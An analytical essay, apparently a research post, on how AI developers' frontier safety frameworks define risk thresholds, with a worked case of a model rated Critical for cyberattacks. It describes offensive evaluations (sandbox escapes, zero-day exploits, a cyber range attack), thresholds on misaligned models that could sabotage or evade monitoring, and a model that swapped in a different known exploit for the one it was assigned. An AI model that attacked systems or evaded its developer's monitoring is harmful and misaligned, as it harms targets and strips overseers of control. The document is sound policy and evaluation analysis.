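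The modellers reply that publishing the numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Claude's simulated specialists, for instance, were divided over whether would-be ransomware groups mainly lack technical skill, which AI can supply, or money and criminal contacts, which it can't. Researchers could investigate that question. Capability thresholds are open to such disagreements too, because an expert who chooses V6 over V8 makes a similar judgement without showing the calculation.

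Still, the disagreement limits how people can use the results. The modellers put the number of ransomware groups between 1 and 40, and changing that number alone moves the baseline estimate from about $10 million to $410 million a year, so the model can't show whether harm is above a limit of $100 million. It is better at estimating how much AI increases the harm, because an error in the starting number of groups affects the estimates with and without AI equally. The modellers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities.

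Another objection is that attackers and defenders adapt. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt victims' data but now increasingly only steals it, so a model that requires encryption will miss many of its attacks. The nine models also leave out new defences, on the grounds that attackers tend to adopt AI faster, which could make the estimates too high if defenders catch up. Analysts can update a Bayesian network as the evidence changes, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this takes continuing work and requires reviewing the structure as well as the numbers. Entirely new attacks are even harder to model, because an attack that nobody carries out today has a baseline of zero, which stays zero whatever increase it is multiplied by.

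A figure such as $102 million can also look far more certain than it is. Broad bands and probability distributions show the uncertainty, unlike a single score. But a range covers only the uncertainty that experts thought to include. It doesn't account for paths missing from the model, and experts may be overconfident about the paths the model includes.

Average harm can also obscure the risk of rare disasters. A hundred thefts that each cost $1 million have the same expected harm as a 1% chance of a $10 billion attack, but a society may be much less willing to accept the second. The modellers suggest estimating rare, extreme losses separately and reporting the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which could be $1 billion in damage or 100 deaths, the figures the AI company xAI uses to define catastrophic misuse. How high a probability to accept is a decision for society, and Jackson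 and colleagues point out that the people cyberattacks would harm have little influence over the companies that release the models.

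## How published frameworks turn capabilities into risk levels

Developers usually assign a risk level by comparing the model with a written description of what a dangerous model could do, rather than by calculating expected harm. The use of "and" and "or" in that description determines which models it covers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies and names capability thresholds as an element they share.

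### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability and defines two levels in each. High covers models that significantly increase an existing kind of risk, and Critical covers models that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In simplified wording:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, so that they can create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, **or** completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without people |
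| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to larger attacks, including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets **or** automating the discovery **and** exploitation of useful flaws | Exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems unaided, **or** carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
| Self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Works as a superhuman research scientist, **or** makes progress five times as fast for several months |

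A model can reach High in cybersecurity through whole operations or through software flaws. The route through software flaws contains an "and", so a model that finds flaws but can't exploit them doesn't qualify. The word "including" suggests that other ways of removing bottlenecks would count too. (Irregular's summary of High, with its remote zero-day exploits and stealthy intrusions, is more specific than this wording.)

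In the data-theft example, System Z (V7, S2, L5, E3) can't complete any path by itself, but it may well be High under OpenAI's definition if it can find and exploit flaws without help. That definition in effect contains a requirement set for attackers who can already do everything else, but none for attackers who only need help deceiving people. System X, with S9 and little else, would probably stay below High, although the criminal group described earlier could use it to steal data.

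OpenAI uses its biological tests as indicators for the whole category of biological and chemical threats, because biological threats can be more severe. That works only if ability in the two fields rises together. A model that was strong in chemistry but weak in biology could help someone make a chemical weapon without doing well on the biological tests.

The consequences of reaching High depend on the category. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires strong security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) before large-scale use inside the company. In self-improvement, it requires only the security controls. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified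 adequate safeguards.

OpenAI assigns these levels only to dangers it tracks, and it tracks a danger only if the danger meets all five of its conditions. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe threat that nobody can measure yet therefore has no High level. OpenAI puts capabilities that fail a condition, such as help with nuclear weapons, into separate research categories.

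OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its *Preparedness Framework*, to meet Californian and EU rules. It sorts models into three tiers for most risks. For cyberattacks and biological threats, Tier 3 repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical definitions almost word for word, and Tier 2 closely follows High. But the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If OpenAI had derived its capability levels from limits on harm, limits this far apart should probably have produced different levels. The matching text suggests that it set the levels some other way.

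The examples that accompany the tiers can change the logic from "or" to "and". A model can meet the Tier 2 definition for cyberattacks through either whole operations or software flaws. But the example describes a model that scales up existing attacks, shows technical novelty in exploiting flaws, runs campaigns and does so consistently. An assessor who used the example as a checklist would wrongly conclude that a model meeting the definition by only one route falls below Tier 2.

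OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers, which it calls exploratory, seem to require a combination of capabilities. A Tier 2 model is both about as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks and able to reliably evade detection. Under a literal reading of that definition, a model that evaded every monitor but worked at the level of a competent junior would stay in Tier 1.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers cyberattacks by human users. Anthropic addresses those in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's law. The framework describes a tiered system for cyberattacks,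 sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The older policy remains voluntary and sets out what the company considers best practice.

The threshold for misaligned systems is unusual because it depends only partly on capability. Anthropic applies it to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and in secret. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. A developer can therefore keep a capable model below the threshold by restricting its access, and an unchanged model can cross the threshold when a company starts to depend on it.

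Anthropic commits to less at each threshold than it recommends to the industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits to at least its existing protections at the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. At the sabotage threshold it commits to describing its models' capabilities and its monitoring, and at the research threshold to pursuing goals from its safety roadmap. Anthropic says it can't commit alone to making the strong arguments for safety that it recommends, because if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies could end up in the lead.

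### Levels defined by their results

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has critical capability levels and, since April 2026, lower tracked levels in some domains. Under the September 2025 version, a model reached the critical level for cyberattacks if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is based on the result, so any path that leads to enough harm counts, even if nobody has listed it. But it doesn't specify which capabilities to test, so two teams could apply it with quite different lists of paths.

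Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which models shouldn't cross. A model below the yellow line can go into routine use with monitoring. Past the yellow line, the developer strengthens safeguards and restricts deployment, and past the red line it suspends development, deployment or both. The framework analyses risks by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. A harmful scenario presumably needs all three, so a developer may be able to prevent it by changing where and how people use the model, as with Anthropic's sabotage threshold.

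### Rules from Brussels and Sacramento

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI prescribes the form of a framework and leaves most of the content to developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the main requirement as clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk, with an explanation of how they guide decisions. Developers must define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities, may add other measures such as risk estimates, and must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. METR's (2025) template framework, based mainly on the Code, has a section for estimating when models will reach higher tiers.

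OpenAI's legal framework has no cyber tier above Tier 3, so if a model met Tier 3, the company would have to write a higher tier to satisfy the requirement for an unreached one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is already rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because models are approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework. As eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* explains, the developers set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities themselves. The law does define catastrophic risk, and the definition joins two conditions with "and". A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model also has to contribute in one of three ways:

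- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Criminals who closely direct a model during a cyberattack therefore seem to fall outside the definition, however much damage they do. A framework that covered only what the law defines as catastrophic could leave out the criminal group that uses System X.

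### Three kinds of "or"

The frameworks use "or" for alternative capabilities, alternative actors and alternative evidence, and each calls for different tests.

Some risk levels can be reached through any one of several capabilities, as with OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity. Evaluators can rule out such a level only if the model falls short on every one of those capabilities.

**Alternative actors** are people or systems with different skills who could use the same model. A skilled attacker can do whatever a novice can on any single path, so saying that "novices or experts" can complete a path means the same as saying that experts can. The distinction is still useful because the experts may not have needed the model and may be able to do other kinds of harm. OpenAI's biological levels reflect this distinction. High covers novices and known threats, while Critical covers experts and new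 threats, or a model that works without people. Evaluators need separate trials for novices and experts, because a model could teach novices established methods without helping experts. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers both individuals and groups with basic technical training, so a trial with people working alone might miss what a small team could do.

**Alternative evidence** gives assessors two ways to tell that a threshold has been reached, without adding another path to the threat. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has a leading indicator, which is a superhuman research agent, and a lagging indicator, which is progress at five times the 2024 pace sustained for several months. A company that waited for the lagging indicator would already have been developing models for months at the pace the threshold was meant to warn about.

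Accepting either of two signs catches more real dangers but raises more false alarms. Suppose each sign has an 80% chance of appearing when a model is over the threshold and a 10% chance of appearing when it isn't, and the errors are independent:

| Rule | Real crossings caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either sign is enough | 96% | 19% |
| Both signs are necessary | 64% | 1% |

If missing a crossing is much worse than a false alarm, "or" is the better choice. But assessors shouldn't treat the two signs like two capabilities. Both signs are evidence about the same fact, so the absence of one weakens the evidence from the other. By contrast, a model's failure at deception doesn't cast doubt on a successful exploit.

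### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has all of this in one definition. In outline, a company-wide finding that the threshold is met requires

full replacement of researchers **or** [(doubling observed **or** doubling expected) **and** automation plausibly a substantial cause **and** further acceleration likely].

Full replacement means that models could do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would give an 81-fold gain in one year, because the second year's progress multiplies the first's.

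The pace has to be double either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. In July 2026 Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research dramatically faster but progress was constant or slowing for other reasons, because there might be no reason to expect the trend to speed up.

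The evidence was close to the threshold for months. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, recounts that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. That is only 1.5% below 2, a gap surely smaller than the uncertainty in any measure of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

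On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

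Acting on expectations makes sense here because a benchmark records faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, but it also makes the finding hard to check. METR could examine the acceleration that had already appeared in Anthropic's data, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from telling the public about forecasts for future models. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. The lack of detail hasn't made Anthropic look safer than it is, since the company announced that it had crossed a line. But the same reliance on expectations could protect a developer that privately expected acceleration and chose not to say so.

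The threshold doesn't require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic's plans include recording all critical AI development work and having AI systems search the records for threats. They also include ambitious security research and regular checks of whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic promises an outside review of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. It also promises to delay development if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. "Highly capable" describes a model that crosses the research threshold, whereas the November finding is about the pace of progress, so it is unclear whether the finding triggers these promises when Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model has crossed the threshold.

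### From several threats to one level

A developer that has assessed several threats can give each its own level, use the level of the worst one, or judge their combined risk. OpenAI combines the first two approaches. Within a category, the worst threat determines the level, because a model that meets either half of a Critical definition counts as Critical. Each category keeps its own level, so a model can be High in cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement. OpenAI also has some requirements that apply across categories, such as a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model is High or Critical in any of them.

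Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections for CBRN threats and cybersecurity. The CBRN section contains separate assessments against the critical and tracked levels.

Separate levels for each threat let a developer choose measures that fit the danger, since a filter for dangerous biology does nothing about cyberattacks. But they can obscure a high combined risk. Suppose a developer accepts at most a 5% chance of catastrophe a year from each of three threats, and a model has a 4% chance for each. Each threat is within its limit, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%. Setting the overall level by the worst threat wouldn't help, because that threat's chance is also 4%. The EU's Code therefore requires developers to judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, as well as each separate risk. Anthropic does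 something similar in its risk reports. For misaligned models, its *Risk Report* (2026) assesses specific pathways and then the overall risk.

Threats can also make one another worse. OpenAI notes that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act independently for a long time might evade the company's isolation and monitoring, which would make every other risk, including biological ones, harder to track. Taking the maximum over the categories doesn't account for this, because the danger comes from a combination of capabilities in different categories. An assessor could add a threat model for that combination, with its own requirement set.

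### Safeguards for a path or for a level

Safeguards can close one path or protect against everything at a given level. If path B (trick an employee) is the only open path in the data-theft example, the developer could block requests for deceptive messages. This would inconvenience few other users, but it would no longer prevent the theft once the model could take path A, which doesn't need deception.

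Protection against theft of the model applies to a risk level as a whole, because a thief can remove all the filters at once. Google DeepMind ties this protection to its levels. In April 2026 it raised the standard for misuse risks to Security Level 2+. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this standard as adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. OpenAI's security controls also apply to every model that is High in any tracked category, whichever route it took to that level.

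Anthropic's plan to counter new chemical and biological weapons would extend its existing protections to more kinds of request, covering the most likely routes to such weapons. Anthropic would also identify the most worrying pathways and send policymakers recommendations for detecting them early. Such measures outside the company could help even if someone used another company's model.

It seems best to base security and monitoring on the risk level, because they don't depend on a complete list of paths, and to add filters for the paths known to be open. A developer that relies only on filters needs to be much more confident that its list is complete.

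### Are the thresholds too vague?

The definitions above depend on phrases such as "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" and "significantly help", which the developer interprets when it has a model to release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cyber level vague and objects to its focus on automation, because AI could make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. This objection is fair because both of the named routes require automation, although the general phrase about removing bottlenecks might cover such a model.

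The requirement sets behind the definitions are mostly unpublished. OpenAI maintains a threat model for each tracked category, which an internal safety group approves, and decides in advance which test results would indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. Neither of its frameworks lists those results. Outsiders can see from the "or" in the definition of High that a model can reach that level in more than one way, but they can't tell how good at exploitation it has to be.

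*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment from December 2025, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the process. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 52%, which means much of the shortfall came from not using known methods. Almost no company quantified the risk it would tolerate, named the capabilities at which it would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown risks. Risk modelling counts towards the score for identifying risks, and full marks require a company to publish its risk models with any dangerous information removed. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so the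 scores are a better guide to common weaknesses than to any one company's current framework.

Developers have reasons for keeping their frameworks general. Anthropic lists public safety, trade secrets, privacy and legal duties as reasons to omit material from its risk reports. In 2024 it stopped naming its tests in advance because they could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger justified, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It now also considers a fixed list of safeguards for future models too rigid. Anthropic acknowledges that this flexibility has a drawback, since one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

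The history of Anthropic's research threshold supports both sides. The February 2026 wording could have meant doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. It revised the threshold again in July, saying the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize", and declared in November that the threshold had been met. A rigid definition from February might have given the wrong answer. But when a company edits a threshold twice in the months before crossing it, someone else needs to check the edits. Anthropic makes this possible by publishing each version with the changes marked.

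Legal penalties may discourage companies from setting precise thresholds. Anthropic notes that under SB 53, developers face fines if they don't keep the commitments in their frameworks. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to act when a model reaches "V6 at a 50% success rate" than a promise to act when a model gives "substantial" help. The law would work better if regulators also asked how an outsider could tell that a model had crossed each threshold.

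The need to withhold dangerous details doesn't justify withholding everything else. For cyberattacks, a developer could keep its tests private but publish that it considered three paths, that all of them need lateral movement, and that its minimums assume a skilled attacker and a 50% success rate. Nobody would learn how to attack a company from that. For biological threats, even the list of bottlenecks might help someone, so confidential review is probably better. When METR did a confidential review at Anthropic, its evaluators saw the private report and could say publicly that they thought the published version understated the acceleration. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from their review, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing information.

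## A worked case in OpenAI's ratings of GPT-6 Astra

Outsiders can trace much of how OpenAI got from test results to a risk level for GPT-6 Astra, because the company published the definition it applied and a good deal of its evidence. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of strong test results. It immediately began tightening its security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new rules. On September 1, after more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company released it two days later.

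### The two conditions

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it satisfies either of these conditions:

- The zero-day condition: without human intervention, the model can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits, at all levels of severity.
- The whole-attack condition: given only a broad goal, the model can invent a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets.

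This is the any-one-set rule with two requirement sets, written in words instead of levels. The zero-day condition requires no skill at moving through a network, deceiving people or staying hidden. The whole-attack condition requires skill at planning and at every step of an attack, but it doesn't mention zero-days, so a new combination of known weaknesses might be enough. It also doesn't require success against "many" targets. A model could therefore meet one condition and fall well short of the other.

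### Evidence on zero-day exploits

The most direct evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from two assessments on real, widely used software. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and could run up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts only supervised for safety and checked the results, whereas researchers who work with AI agents normally suggest ideas and steer the agents away from dead ends.

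In the first assessment, Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack that escaped a browser's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the other assessment, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

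The experts intervened once, by pointing Astra at the official release. They changed the target but didn't suggest how to attack it, so the result still seems to be good evidence of autonomy. The attack on the operating system has a different limit, because the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine.

Astra also had the source code, which attackers often lack. OpenAI separately tested how well models work without it using SRE-Bench, a set of 262 compiled programs that a model has to understand. Given four tries at each, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%.

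Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. That result is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the flaws are already known, the benchmark tests whether a model can develop exploits but not whether it can discover flaws. A model also gets full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeded half the time would get full credit on about 97% of the flaws (1 − 0.5⁵) if its attempts were independent.

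The results are probably also contaminated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI accepts that exposure to old flaws may have inflated the score, so it built an internal version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra took control much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

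Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses, and all but one of the flaws in them are zero-days. Astra broke 10 targets and Sol broke one. Astra broke four of the five runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of the 14 programs that read files, and one of the three that control outgoing network traffic. OpenAI's own security doesn't depend on these components, because an attacker who broke one would still face further barriers.

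Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 and Sol solved 34:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty didn't hold for these models. An evaluator therefore couldn't infer a capability level from these results in the usual way, which relies on the success rate falling steadily as predicted difficulty rises.

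Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database system, a browser engine and an up-to-date phone. The database flaw let Astra run its own code on the server. The other two were more limited. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. The phone flaw let an app change or delete text messages it only had permission to read.

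Astra did not compromise any of Irregular's fully hardened targets, but its seven failures on Elite challenges are weak evidence of a limit on its ability. If it could solve a third of such challenges, it would still fail seven in a row about 6% of the time.

### What "many" and "hardened" mean

A model can find zero-days in real systems without being rated Critical. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the earlier model found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems, including phones and databases, yet OpenAI rated that model only High. The difference between High and Critical therefore depends heavily on the words "many" and "hardened". OpenAI's announcement of its verdict doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or what standard a system must meet to count as "hardened".

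"Many systems" could mean many products or many installations. If it means products, OpenAI describes two clearly hardened ones that Astra fully compromised, the browser and the operating system. Irregular's database might be a third, but Irregular doesn't count it as fully hardened. Two or three is a low number for "many". If it means installations, one exploit for a popular browser is enough, because the browser runs on a vast number of computers. The condition's wording fits products better, but the number of installations probably matters more for the harm.

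OpenAI and Irregular also seem to use different standards for "hardened". OpenAI applies the word to a browser's official release and to an operating system in a hardened configuration. Irregular reports no success against "fully hardened" targets but doesn't define the phrase. The two findings are compatible because the targets differed and Astra may have had more time and computing power in OpenAI's assessments.

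"Critical systems" is also vague. Hospitals and banks depend on browsers and operating systems, but OpenAI's published results include no attack on industrial controls or a bank's core systems, both of which appear in its threat scenarios.

The evidence therefore supports some parts of the zero-day condition much better than others. Astra can clearly develop severe exploits without guidance, and it has done so against at least two well-protected products. Assessors could disagree about whether that amounts to many hardened critical systems, and one with the same data might reasonably have stopped at "cannot rule out". OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, which favours the stricter rating. The choice of rating may have had little practical effect, since OpenAI had started to strengthen its protections in August.

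### Evidence on whole attacks

When OpenAI made its decision, the main published evidence on the whole-attack condition was Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Astra solved nine of the benchmark's ten long scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. The scenarios test whether a model can plan a long attack, adapt and recover from failures. A model may be able to do this with well-known methods, so the results are weaker evidence that Astra can invent a new strategy.

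Better evidence came three months later, on December 1, 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to attack without help. The institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and its designers planted a way in. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted way in, so a model has to find one that the designers didn't know about.

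In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) adds that the institute spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
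| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen on its ranges before. The institute concluded that the models can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal, which is almost exactly OpenAI's whole-attack condition.

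Astra succeeded in all 11 runs, so its true success rate on this network is at least about 76%, with 95% confidence. The runs don't show how many other networks Astra could compromise, because they all had the same target. The whole-attack condition doesn't require "many" targets, so the small sample matters less here than it would for the zero-day condition.

A more serious problem is that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who has already got in. The runs therefore didn't fully test the first stage of an attack, which "end-to-end" arguably includes. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

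OpenAI's browser assessment partly fills the gap, since compromising a browser is one way to get a foothold. The same model has shown that it can get a foothold and that it can carry out the rest of an attack, but nobody has reported a test in which it did both against one hardened company.

The range also had automated defences but no security team watching and responding. Irregular measured Astra's evasion at 52%, almost the same as Sol's, yet Astra solved Zero Energy every time and Sol never did. This suggests that solving the range depends on other skills and doesn't show whether Astra would get past alert defenders. If a hardened target must have people monitoring it, Zero Energy doesn't qualify. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's technical report, describes the network by its design, as one that experts had reviewed and checked against likely threats.

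Other features of the test could bias the result in either direction. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through. They also had no internet access. The institute tested the models with safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9 reports that the institute regards the results as a lower bound.

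### A verdict that names neither condition

OpenAI summarises its verdict by writing that Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems". This wording loosely follows the zero-day condition. It replaces "hardened" and "critical" with "well-protected", omits the levels of severity, and uses "without a person guiding each step", which is weaker than the condition's "without human intervention". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) has nearly the same sentence.

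*Path to Astra* and the system card both list the two conditions, describe the evidence and conclude that Astra meets the threshold, but neither identifies which condition it meets. Most of the evidence they cite is about exploits, so OpenAI presumably had the zero-day condition in mind. The AI Security Institute was more specific about its own, later evidence.

Under the any-one-set rule, the rating is the same whichever condition a model meets, so OpenAI didn't need to decide which one Astra met. But outsiders need to know which condition to check. Suppose someone showed that Astra's exploits work against very few other products. OpenAI would have to reconsider the rating if it depends on the zero-day condition alone, but not if Astra also meets the whole-attack condition. In one more sentence, OpenAI could have given a verdict for each condition, such as "zero-day condition probably met,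 whole-attack condition undecided".

OpenAI also rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the evaluations that informed the Critical cyber assessment in a separate section from those included only for information, which makes it easier to see which evidence counted towards the level.

### Counting indicators in biology

OpenAI rated Astra High for biological and chemical threats and below High for AI self-improvement. On one self-improvement test, Astra found and fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which was below the company's threshold.

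The biological rating used a different kind of reasoning from the cyber rating. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is practical laboratory skill, especially the ability to work out why an experiment failed. Four tests measure that skill, and each has an "indicative threshold" based on how experts did:

| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as successes |
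|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, although it passed the tacit knowledge test only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes. That adjustment gives an upper limit on the model's ability, so it suits a developer that wants to avoid missing a danger. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High, and added that laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion.

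The four tests are alternative evidence about one obstacle, so a failed test of laboratory skill is a reason to doubt the passes. Failing one of the two cyber conditions has no bearing on the other, because they are separate ways for a model to be dangerous.

For illustration, suppose a model with the skill passes each test 80% of the time, a model without it passes 20% of the time, and the results are independent. An assessor who starts out 50% sure that the model has the skill should be 99.6% sure if it passes all four tests, or 94% sure if it passes three and fails one.

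Counting passes also treats all the tests as equally informative. OpenAI thinks that the test of tacit knowledge could be saturated and that the one on unpublished protocols may be getting close, and it is considering retiring both. If any recent model would pass those two, with or without the skill, passing them is no evidence of the skill. That leaves one pass and one failure, which under the same assumptions returns the assessor's probability to 50%. Passing three out of four tests can therefore be strong evidence or almost none. If the tests had been requirement sets, one sound pass would have been conclusive.

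Even four convincing passes wouldn't show that a path is open, because a novice needs materials, equipment and a plan as well as laboratory skill. The High rating means that OpenAI judged that the model may remove an important obstacle and chose to act on that possibility.

For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of a different obstacle, biological design. In these tests, a model predicts things such as how a change to a protein affects its function. Most of the scores came from versions of Astra that don't refuse requests. Astra failed all four tests, coming closest on one about a virus that researchers use to carry genes, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Sol had scored 0.529 on that test, so there was no sign of progress. On the protein test, Astra's better score was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the thresholds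 for its three new tests, and it calls them preliminary.

These results would rule out the Critical level if design ability were a blocking set by itself. Weak design ability blocks the route in which the model helps an expert create a new threat, if the expert can't supply the design skill. But a model is also Critical if it completes the whole engineering cycle without people, and that route might depend more on laboratory automation than on new designs. OpenAI plans to monitor five obstacles (creative ideas, design, laboratory help, operational help and automation), but the four tests cover only design.

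They also test prediction rather than design. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave two versions of Astra a protein design task. They were the first of the models it had tested to produce workable proteins within the limits on time and computing power. Success on one task is far from a dangerous capability, but it is a reason to test design more directly. The verdict that Astra isn't Critical in biology looks reasonable on these results, but it depends on weaknesses that OpenAI has only partly measured.

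### Safeguards for two pathways

OpenAI planned its cyber safeguards around who would start an attack. A malicious person could use Astra to develop exploits or run an operation, or Astra could take a harmful action that nobody had authorised. The second case needs no malicious user, so it can cause harm inside the company before a model is released.

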